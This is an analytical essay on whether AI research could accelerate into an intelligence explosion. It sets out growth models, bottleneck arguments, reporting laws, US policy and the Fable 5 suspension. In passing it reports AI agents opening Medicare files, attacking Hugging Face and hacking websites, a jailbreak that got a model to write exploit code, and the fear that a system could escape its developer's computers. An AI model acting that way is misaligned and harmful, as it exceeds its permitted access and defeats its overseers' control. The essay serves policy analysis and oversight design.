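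Events since then have mostly favoured Hanson and Christiano. AI became useful and profitable well before anyone could plausibly call it AGI, and no project has left the others far behind. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months. But world output is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year that Christiano's four-year doubling requires, so nobody knows whether that doubling will come first. Yudkowsky's mechanism also remains untested, because it needs a self-sustaining feedback loop. Researchers have since tried to estimate the loop's strength.

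### A model of the feedback loop

The usual model comes from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how little compute it needs to reach a given ability. Its growth rate, g, depends on the amount of research labour, L, and on how good the software already is:

g = c × L^λ / A^β

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 0.9, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.87 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.6, each doubling of software quality slows progress by about a third unless labour grows.

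As long as people do the research, companies have to keep hiring to maintain the pace. After full automation, copies of the software do the research. If each copy needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies. L then grows in proportion to A, so g is proportional to A^(λ − β).

Call the difference λ − β ε. If ε is positive, the extra labour more than makes up for the harder ideas, and each improvement speeds up the next. This is the same condition as r above 1, where r, the returns to research effort, is λ/β. Since A grows at rate g, g itself grows at rate εg, which gives

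g(t) = g₀ / (1 − εg₀t)

where g₀ is the pace at the moment of full automation. The pace reaches ten times g₀ when the bottom of the fraction falls to 0.1, after 0.9/(εg₀) years.

Suppose software efficiency is tripling every year at that moment, so g₀ is ln 3, or 1.10. With λ = 0.9 and β = 0.6, r is 1.5 and ε is 0.3. The pace rises tenfold after 0.9 / (0.3 × 1.10) = 2.7 years. It doubles in the first 1.5 years and reaches tenfold only 1.2 years later, so someone who waited for a clear doubling would have let more than half the time before the tenfold rise pass.

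With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75, r is 0.8 and ε is −0.15. The denominator now grows over time, so the pace halves after 1 / (0.15 × 1.10), or about 6 years. By then, the software would still be about 100 times as efficient as at the start.

The second example starts from today's pace, but full automation would probably also bring a sudden jump in labour, because one company could run so many copies. If labour increased tenfold overnight, the pace would jump to about 4 times its old value (10^0.6), then decline to that value over about four and a half years. The first year would bring about as much progress as three years at the old pace. Progress could therefore be unusually rapid for several years even if r is below 1, which rules out growth that keeps accelerating.

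### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Using this model, Chan and colleagues estimate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about 17 months. They take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9.

| | λ | β | r | Yearly software gain at the start | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First example | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3 times | Tenfold pace after 2.7 years |
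| Second example, without the jump in labour | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 3 times | Half the pace after 6 years |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | About 6 times | Tenfold pace after 1.4 years |

Their r is lower than in the first example, yet the pace rises sooner. The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but the time this takes depends on ε and the starting pace. According to the supplement to their paper, they assume that software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. Starting at that pace would by itself cut the wait in the first example from 2.7 years to 1.6. Their larger ε, 0.39, then cuts it to 15 months. They get 17 months instead because they allow a full 4.5 months for the first doubling and then make each doubling take 76% as long as the one before.

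A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never got in each other's way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) notes that the standard model keeps λ at or below 1 for this reason. If λ were 0.9 and r stayed at 1.39, the formula would give almost two years instead of 15 months.

The data are also thin. The 90% intervals for r in the three areas are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of them r could easily be below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who published papers, which is a crude substitute for counting staff at secretive companies. Compute was also growing quickly in the years they studied. If it caused some of the progress they credited to researchers, the true r is lower. But most such estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training,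 and including them could make r higher. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few per cent a year.

The 17 months would begin only at full automation, and forecasts of that date vary. Thomas Kwa used a simple model, listed in METR's informal research *Notes*, to forecast 99% automation of AI research at around 2032. Chan and colleagues think people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within the next few years.

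### Compute for experiments

The model so far includes only labour, but AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If a million automated researchers have to share the chips that a thousand people used, most of them may spend their time waiting.

In 2025, Whitfill and Wu used data from leading AI companies to estimate how far labour can replace compute. They fitted the data in two ways and found that extra labour could replace compute quite easily in one, but not in the one that allowed for the growing size of the largest models.

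Chan and colleagues conclude from these limited data that software alone could not cause an explosion if the compute needed for useful experiments grows in proportion to the compute used in the largest training runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

The dispute is about how large an experiment must be to be informative. If it must use at least 1% of the compute of a full training run, a company with a fixed stock of chips can run the same number of experiments a year however good its algorithms become. This is because better algorithms improve the experiment and the full run equally. If small experiments remain informative, better algorithms reduce the compute they need, so the company can run more.

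In a middle case, research effort depends equally on labour and compute. With compute fixed, 100 times the labour produces only 10 times the effort. In the first example above, this would cut λ from 0.9 to 0.45 and r from 1.5 to 0.75, so the pace would fall instead of rising.

Past research supports both sides. Developers have long used small models to predict the loss of large ones, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable methods show their full advantage only at scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A reaches T, and then have no effect until the company gets more chips. They suggest that companies could settle more of the question by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper method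 would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

More capable AI can also generate revenue to buy more chips, which creates a second feedback loop. This loop is slower because data centres take time to build and people can block them. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

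### Tasks that resist automation

The tasks left to people limit the overall speed, however fast the automated work becomes. Cunningham and colleagues show how a similar limit could produce a "growth spurt". Suppose training has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Training then needs 50.5% of the original compute, so it becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress then stalls until somebody improves the other part. Some parts also have low ceilings. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

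They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model less expensive to run, and to help less with designing new kinds of network. The early months of a spurt could look just like those of a lasting explosion, so METR's measurement of Anthropic's faster progress can't distinguish the two on its own.

However, AI might automate the remaining tasks too. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

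Data could be another bottleneck, though perhaps a weaker one for AI research than for other work. An agent can produce new training data about AI research by changing a training method, running it and checking whether it helped. An acceleration might therefore be limited to fields with such quick feedback, which Cunningham and colleagues consider more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. They also note that a narrow system might discover a method that lets models learn efficiently from experience, which could spread the acceleration to other fields.

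### Training time and infinite growth

A large training run can take three months or more, and a model can't help build its successor until it has been trained. Chan and colleagues mention that a company could get around this delay by continuing to improve one model after pre-training, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. They have no direct evidence of how much either can help.

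Ord shows that this delay changes the mathematics. In the formula above, the pace becomes infinite after 1/(εg₀) years, which is 3.0 years in the first example, though nobody expects that to happen literally. Ord calls the time taken by one pass through the feedback loop the generation time. Each generation adds a finite improvement, so infinite growth by a certain date would require infinitely many generations, and the generation time would have to shrink towards zero.

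Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if each new generation of computers takes at least, say, a month, there can be at most 48 generations in four years, and growth stays finite however large each improvement is.

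Finite growth can still be extremely fast. If each generation took three months and made software ten times as efficient, efficiency would rise 10,000-fold in a year. Ord points out that making research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines took over the work, then continue at a steady but much higher rate, and finally level off. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, he says self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but he considers one a credible possibility.

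Ord also warns against reading too much into a graph. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is accelerating, but it would never become infinite if it continued in the same way. A measure can also go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If a system stopped making mistakes on a certain kind of task, the average time between its failures would become infinite, while its success rate would only reach 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon has this problem to some extent.

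He also defines r differently, as 1 + λ − β, which gives 1.3 in the first example instead of 1.5. Both versions cross 1 at the same point, but their other values aren't interchangeable.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three numbers, and a product above 1 means that it could.

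1. **How much research effort improves software.** They estimate this at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. In the model above, this number is r.
2. **How much better software improves ability.** They estimate this at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.
3. **How much greater ability increases research effort.** Nobody has measured this well. For the product to exceed 1, it has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15% more research productivity for each point on the index.

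Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, so the true product may be lower.

The result depends heavily on the values used. With the r of 1.39 that Chan and colleagues use, the product would be 0.78. If software efficiency were improving tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, while research inputs still tripled, the product would be about 1.2 and the loop would already sustain itself. Technical workers in METR's survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which gives a product between 0.14 and 0.28.

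The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each extra point is growing. They estimate that the loop would sustain itself if research productivity doubled over fewer than 4.5 points. Chan and colleagues read the same work as evidence that the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. In the same model, a loop strength of 0.56 eventually multiplies the progress that more people and chips would bring by 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. So Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, without runaway acceleration, and its progress might settle at the new pace.

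Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more sceptical. In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Using the 0.56 above, the loop would need to be only 1.8 times as strong, but using the figures from METR's survey, it would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong, which overlaps with Naam's range. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from different beliefs about how much AI helps researchers today.

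Naam's most interesting evidence is OpenAI's record of how its models performed on its own research tasks. They succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate fell to 80% at a task length of about 15 minutes, and July's results were no better than those for the first seven months of the year as a whole. METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could reach the same 80% rate on METR's programming tasks at a length of three hours. METR found a similar gap in another study, in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

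Naam accepts that OpenAI's tasks and METR's aren't directly comparable. Success rates could also stay flat while ability rises, because researchers probably give models harder jobs as they improve. Still, an AI that needs help with one short task in seven is far from running a research programme by itself, and Naam's figures are a good reason to distrust forecasts based only on benchmarks.

Forecasters were also doubtful before the latest acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025 METR asked experts and people with strong forecasting records whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters, and even 8% is a substantial risk for premise 3.

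### From abilities to effects

Even if AI abilities grew quickly, their effects could come slowly enough to leave time to respond. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue this in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products and spreading those products through the economy. The later stages depend on people changing their habits, companies reorganising and regulators approving risky uses, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic effects to take decades.

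So far the evidence supports them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that printing, industrialisation and nuclear weapons all caused upheaval, but institutions eventually adapted to each. He does not conclude that AI must follow the same pattern. He proposes watching whether schools, labour markets and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months, and whether AI systems begin to improve their own training without human oversight. The historical cases are limited evidence because none of those technologies could do research on its own successor.

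Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, gives a different reason to expect delay. A more intelligent researcher can choose better experiments but can't make cells grow faster. In his simulation, a researcher picks the best available idea with probability q and otherwise picks at random. If a share p of all ideas work, the chance of picking one that works is q + (1 − q)p. Suppose one idea in ten works. A researcher with q = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time and a superintelligence with q = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time, so the superintelligence is 4.8 times as fast. If fewer ideas work, its advantage grows, but it can't exceed ninefold (0.9/0.1).

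That limit follows from the numbers Luuk chose for the two researchers, and it would be much higher for a weaker human baseline. He also holds the time per test fixed in his simulation, whereas a real superintelligence might design quicker tests, run many at once or replace some with computer simulations. The argument is more convincing for experiments that depend on one another. If a drug needs ten experiments in sequence and each takes six months, development takes five years even if every choice is perfect.

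*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that slow experiments would hold back drug development and particle physics. It still predicts a century of technological progress in under a decade, because AI research labour is growing hundreds of times faster than human research labour. To illustrate this pace, it describes the twentieth century running at ten times the speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

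Both sides expect digital work to speed up first. In Luuk's simulation, a perfect researcher needed 902 units of time in a physical field, where each test took 100 units, and about 9 in a digital one, where each test took one. He accepts that the protection he describes is weakest in digital work. AI research is digital, and AI companies can use a new model internally as soon as it is ready, without waiting for customers, hospitals or factories to adopt it. Slow adoption could therefore give workers and businesses years to adjust, while anyone trying to keep control of the systems inside those companies could have much less time.

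## Whether regulation could respond in time

Premise 4 of the argument for waiting is that institutions can act effectively in the time a warning gives them. Someone first has to notice that something has happened, and the people with power have to agree that it calls for action. Then they have to decide what to do, and someone has to make companies comply. The response comes in time only if these four steps together take less time than the gap between the warning and the danger.

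### Noticing and agreeing

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files held by Medicare, a public health insurance programme. OpenAI found out in August, and the government in September. OpenAI traced the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents in only nine days, but in that case the victim had raised the alarm. When no victim complains, the only evidence may be in the company's own records, which someone has to check.

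Agreeing can take just as long. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research by 15 July, and people still disagreed about the company's acceleration when METR published its study in November. Dean Ball reports in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional (2026), that some prominent people in AI safety said the findings made them feel physically ill. He writes that sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, objected that Anthropic had redacted too much of the evidence, or attributed the acceleration to Anthropic's spending on compute.

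Ball now works at OpenAI but was also giving only his own views. He adds that METR ruled out only *training* compute as the cause. Anthropic also uses compute to run its models as programmers and experimenters, and every leading company has enormously increased this use. His point gives a reasonable person grounds to hesitate, which is enough to delay a response, even though it doesn't refute METR's measurement.

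### Deciding and enforcing

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, about 64 months after the proposal. For most of that period, the length of task that AI can complete doubled roughly every seven months, which gives about nine doublings, or a 500-fold increase. At the more recent rate of one doubling every four months, 64 months would allow 16 doublings, a 65,000-fold increase.

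The 64-month figure also slightly overstates how slowly the EU responded, because its original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives 44 months. California took only 23 months. A state senator introduced the state's first bill on the most advanced models in February 2024, the governor vetoed it, and a milder law took effect in January 2026.

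| Part | Case | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | Medicare files, June to September 2026 | About 3 months |
| Agreeing | Anthropic's threshold, July to November 2026 | Nearly 4 months, without agreement |
| Deciding | EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 40 months |
| Enforcing | EU AI Act, entry into force to enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models | 24 months |

These add up to 71 months, or nearly six years. The total is only an illustration, because no single response has taken exactly this course and the AI Act covers far more than the most advanced models. But using California's 23 months instead of the EU's 64 still gives a total of two and a half years.

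### What the reporting laws require

Laws that make companies report incidents should shorten the first part. California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois has followed with SB 315. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how the California, New York and EU rules and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, treat internal deployment, a company's use of a model within the company.

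| Rules | Start | Deadline for reporting incidents | Internal deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Serious incidents at any stage of a model's life | Probably covered, though no one has tested this |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Covered, with confidential summaries of risk every quarter |
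| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | Covered, with the same quarterly summaries |
| Federal bill | Not law | None for incidents | No enforcement until the company releases the system |

None of these deadlines would have made much difference in the Medicare case. They start only when the developer learns of the incident, so the delay from June to August would have stayed the same. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened only the wait between August and September. California's law mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, so it might not apply to an agent that only opened files.

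Kwon and Casper find other gaps. Both state laws require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The quarterly summaries contain the company's conclusions but not its test data, and regulators have no independent way to check the conclusions. A system can also change a great deal between summaries. A company might assess it in January, then retrain it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. If the company considers each change minor, it need not disclose anything until the next summary.

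In the EU, a developer must submit a detailed report on a model when it puts the model on the market. For a model kept in-house, regulators mostly see a general description of the company's safety procedures. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. New York reduces that problem by making large developers register, though registration doesn't reveal which systems they are running. New York also has no equivalent to California's protection for employees who report dangers.

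### What changes once the system exists

Even if a government notices a breakthrough quickly and has the law it needs, it could be too late to return to the situation before it, because a finished system is much harder to control than a planned one.

A finished model is a set of files. If it has a trillion weights of one byte each, the files total a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. A government can order a company to delete its copy but can't recall a stolen one. The RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI research agents already have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code and models. An attacker who took control of such an agent could subtly influence the systems it helps to build. A thief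 would still need a lot of chips to run a leading model at scale, so theft wouldn't immediately let every buyer match the developer.

The company will probably also have used the system for some time before outsiders hear of it. Internal versions often lack the safeguards of the public product. Kwon and Casper describe models that companies train to comply with any request, and internal systems that can change code or start training runs. By the time a regulator learns of such a system, it may already have helped build the next one. Chan and colleagues also worry that a more capable system could escape from its developer's computers and keep running elsewhere, in which case switching off the original would achieve little.

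Finally, an AI system's owner and users will resist losing it. The US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its release. Anthropic objected to the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users, according to *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* (Pygas, 2026). The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to search their internal tools, sales platforms and customer services for anything that relied on the model. If it had been out for three years, that search would have been much harder and the lobbying much stronger.

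David Collingridge described the general form of this problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know the effects, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive.

Half of the Collingridge dilemma supports waiting, though people usually cite it as a reason to act early. The EU's first proposal, in 2021, shows how early rules can go wrong. It classified AI by its uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, and lawmakers then had to add rules for models that could do almost anything. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. For AI, that favours starting with steps that are easy to reverse, such as gathering information and training officials,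 over trying to write the final rules early.

Whittlestone and Clark made a proposal of this kind in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They wanted governments to measure AI's abilities and effects continuously, with their own staff and tools. They predicted that otherwise officials would be caught by surprise and write hurried, imprecise laws, while industry would pay for measurement that served its own interests. The gap in knowledge they warned about has appeared, but their plan would not have closed it, because they explicitly did not ask for access to anything an ordinary customer couldn't see. An official who followed it perfectly in 2026 would have known nothing about the unreleased models in METR's study. Clark, who worked at Anthropic then and still does, has since joined Chan and colleagues in asking policymakers to consider much deeper access.

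### Regulators who can already act

Some regulators can act within days because a legislature gave them the power years before. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia. China grounded the model the next day, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed on 13 March. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day.

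But the 2019 crash was the second of a 737 MAX. After the first, in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA let the type keep flying for more than four months. It had the legal power to ground the plane the whole time, but did not yet agree that the evidence called for it. A standing power shortens the time it takes to decide and enforce, but it doesn't shorten the two parts that come before.

The nearest equivalent in AI is the suspension of Fable 5. Anthropic launched it and a more restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees. *Claude Fable 5 is back online, the US lifts controls* (John, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer. The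 department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The department used its authority over exports, the first known use of that authority to restrict a particular AI model on national security grounds, according to The National Law Review. The concern was that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. It made the model identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?* reports that Amazon's chief executive helped bring the matter to senior officials, and that Anthropic resisted when the government asked for a fix.

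Anthropic called the problem narrow and claimed that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also complained that it had received no detailed written justification. *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access To Fable 5* points out that Anthropic had just called for a global framework under which governments could temporarily pause dangerous models.

This is good evidence that governments can act quickly on AI. The order came three days after launch, and compliance seems to have been almost immediate. It is weaker evidence that they can act well. An American could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner, so an order based on nationality did not match the problem. It shut out everyone only because Anthropic had no better way to comply. As reported, the order also would not have stopped Anthropic's American staff from using the models to build their successors.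 An export control governs who may have access to a system, but a fast-improving research system could be dangerous even if nobody outside the company used it.

The FAA also has three things that the Commerce Department lacked: engineers who know the aircraft, a published process for returning aircraft to service, and an easy way to check whether an airline has obeyed, since flying a grounded aircraft is hard to hide.

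### Powers prepared in advance

Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare their powers now and activate them as evidence arrives, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking. This is like an if-then commitment, but made by governments and backed by law.

In their study of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their assumptions if an AI system completes software projects of several weeks by itself, or if more than half of AI research is automated. A legislature could use the second event as a trigger for regulation. For example, once a company had automated more than half of its AI research, the law could give it 30 days to start letting outside evaluators test every new model before internal use. The requirement could expire after two years unless lawmakers renewed it.

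With such a law in place, deciding and enforcing would take one month instead of 64, and the total in the table above would fall from 71 months to 8. That would be fast enough if, as Chan and colleagues estimate, it takes about a year and a half to go from full automation to a tenfold pace of progress. But noticing and agreeing would take up seven of the eight months, so the law would be much more useful if somebody were already watching.

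At present, nobody outside the AI companies is tracking how much AI contributes to their research. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much of the research AI does, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. Chan and colleagues propose requiring companies to report to governments and outside auditors in a standard form. The reports would cover the share of research contributions that AI produces, the pace of progress, and incidents involving internal systems. They would also include how each company divides its research spending between people, experiments, and running AI systems that do research. Economists need those figures to estimate whether research is likely to keep accelerating.

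Annual reports would be too slow. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking many indicators in real time, more like the way financial firms follow markets. If monthly reports cut the time to notice a change to one month, and a measure everyone had already accepted cut the time to agree on it to one month, the total would fall from eight months to three. The measure would have to come from outside the AI companies. Anthropic's index relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a company facing a legal trigger at 50% would have a strong reason to rate strictly to stay below it.

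Embedded evaluators could check the reports. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power stations, and another federal agency supervises banks in a similar way. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require the same at certain AI companies. METR's work at Anthropic is the closest example so far. It needed only a small team, but Anthropic chose to allow it and decided what METR could publish. A legal right of access would remove that weakness, but evaluators who work alongside a company's staff every day may still come to see things as the company does.

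Regulators could also act through data centres, because AI research needs large buildings full of chips that are hard to hide. Chan and colleagues want governments to work out with data centre operators how to pause particular research tasks in an emergency. They also suggest that some automated research should take place only on computers with no connection to outside networks, which might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Pausing only the research may be difficult, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon. An operator may not be able to tell the two uses apart without the AI company's help.

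All these measures would be easier to defend if other countries took them too. A country that slows its own companies will want proof that its rivals are doing the same, and Chan and colleagues recommend funding research into how inspectors could get it. The location and number of chips should be easiest to verify. It is much harder to check what the chips are doing without exposing military or commercial secrets.

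### The costs of acting early

Ball mainly worries that fear of recursive self-improvement will lead governments to ban useful research. In Hyperdimensional he distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. He thinks strong recursion has never happened, and sees almost no evidence of it at Anthropic or OpenAI. METR finds faster progress on well-specified tasks, but Ball suspects that people do most of the specifying.

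He would support laws against strong recursion, but he argues that a ban on weak recursion would give up new materials and medicines. It would also damage safety work, because every leading company relies on AI to monitor its agents and study how its models work. He compares the danger to the climate movement, which he thinks began with carbon emissions and came to treat energy use itself as a disease.

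This is a good argument against a ban, but not for waiting. Ball accepts that weak recursion could significantly raise the risks from the best systems over the next year or so, and he supports embedded evaluators, audits and compulsory disclosure of incidents, including harmless ones. Chan and colleagues don't propose to ban AI from AI research. The disagreement is about measures in between, such as their suggestion to limit how far abilities may rise in a given period. Ball's distinction is also hard to apply in advance. If a company moves from one kind of recursion to the other in small steps, only someone inside will see when it does, so a regulator without access can't use the distinction.

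Whether a response is worthwhile depends on its cost, the loss it would prevent and the probability that a dangerous system is near. Suppose reporting rules cost 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20 if such a system is near. They are worthwhile if the probability is above 1/20, or 5%. A long pause might cost 40 and prevent a loss of 100, which makes it worthwhile only above 40%. In the earlier example of warning signs, the probability was 10% before any sign, 25% after the sensitive one and 53% after the strict one. The reporting rules would therefore be worthwhile even without a sign, but the pause only after the strict one.

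The numbers are invented, and people disagree about the real costs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), nearly all of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. But even someone who doubts the estimate should accept that a pause costs far more than a report, so it makes little sense to hold both to the same standard of evidence.

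Governments could also abuse these powers. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows research at every company except one it favours. The Fable 5 order shows how hard it would be for outsiders to detect such abuse. Officials acted on a complaint from Amazon, which has its own interests in AI, and gave Anthropic little explanation. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it is unlikely to have been plotting against the company, and officials may have had good reasons for secrecy, but outsiders could not check. Published criteria, a right of appeal and an expiry date would make abuse harder, and lawmakers have more time to write them carefully before an emergency than during one.

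### Washington in December 2026

The main federal policy is voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on what his administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its main subjects as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

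The companies met officials on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and stressed the need to develop standards for the audits. The auditors may therefore start work before those standards are settled.

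Four months from signature to minimum standards is much faster than any of the laws above. The speed was possible partly because the companies accepted no penalties. A company can leave the accord, and is most likely to do so when a pause would be expensive.

Congress has passed no law of this kind. In June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). At the recent pace, there would be nine doublings in three years.

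In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As written, it would bar states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan announced a change that would let stronger state laws stand, though Broadband Breakfast reports that the full text isn't public. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, a model trained next year with a third of 10^26 operations could match one that the bill covers today but fall below the bill's threshold.

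A bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats won both houses in November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Those majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists ideas that range from compulsory off-switches to a ban on superintelligence, and describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Democrats haven't even agreed on which committee should lead. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

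States may act sooner, but the administration has opposed some of their efforts. Fiefia's bill would have required safety plans to be published and incidents to be reported within 15 days. It passed a Utah House committee without dissent, but died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

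### The US-China dialogue

In September Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also agreed to hold regular talks, the next by November. The channel addresses a real danger. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need a quick and believable way to tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack.

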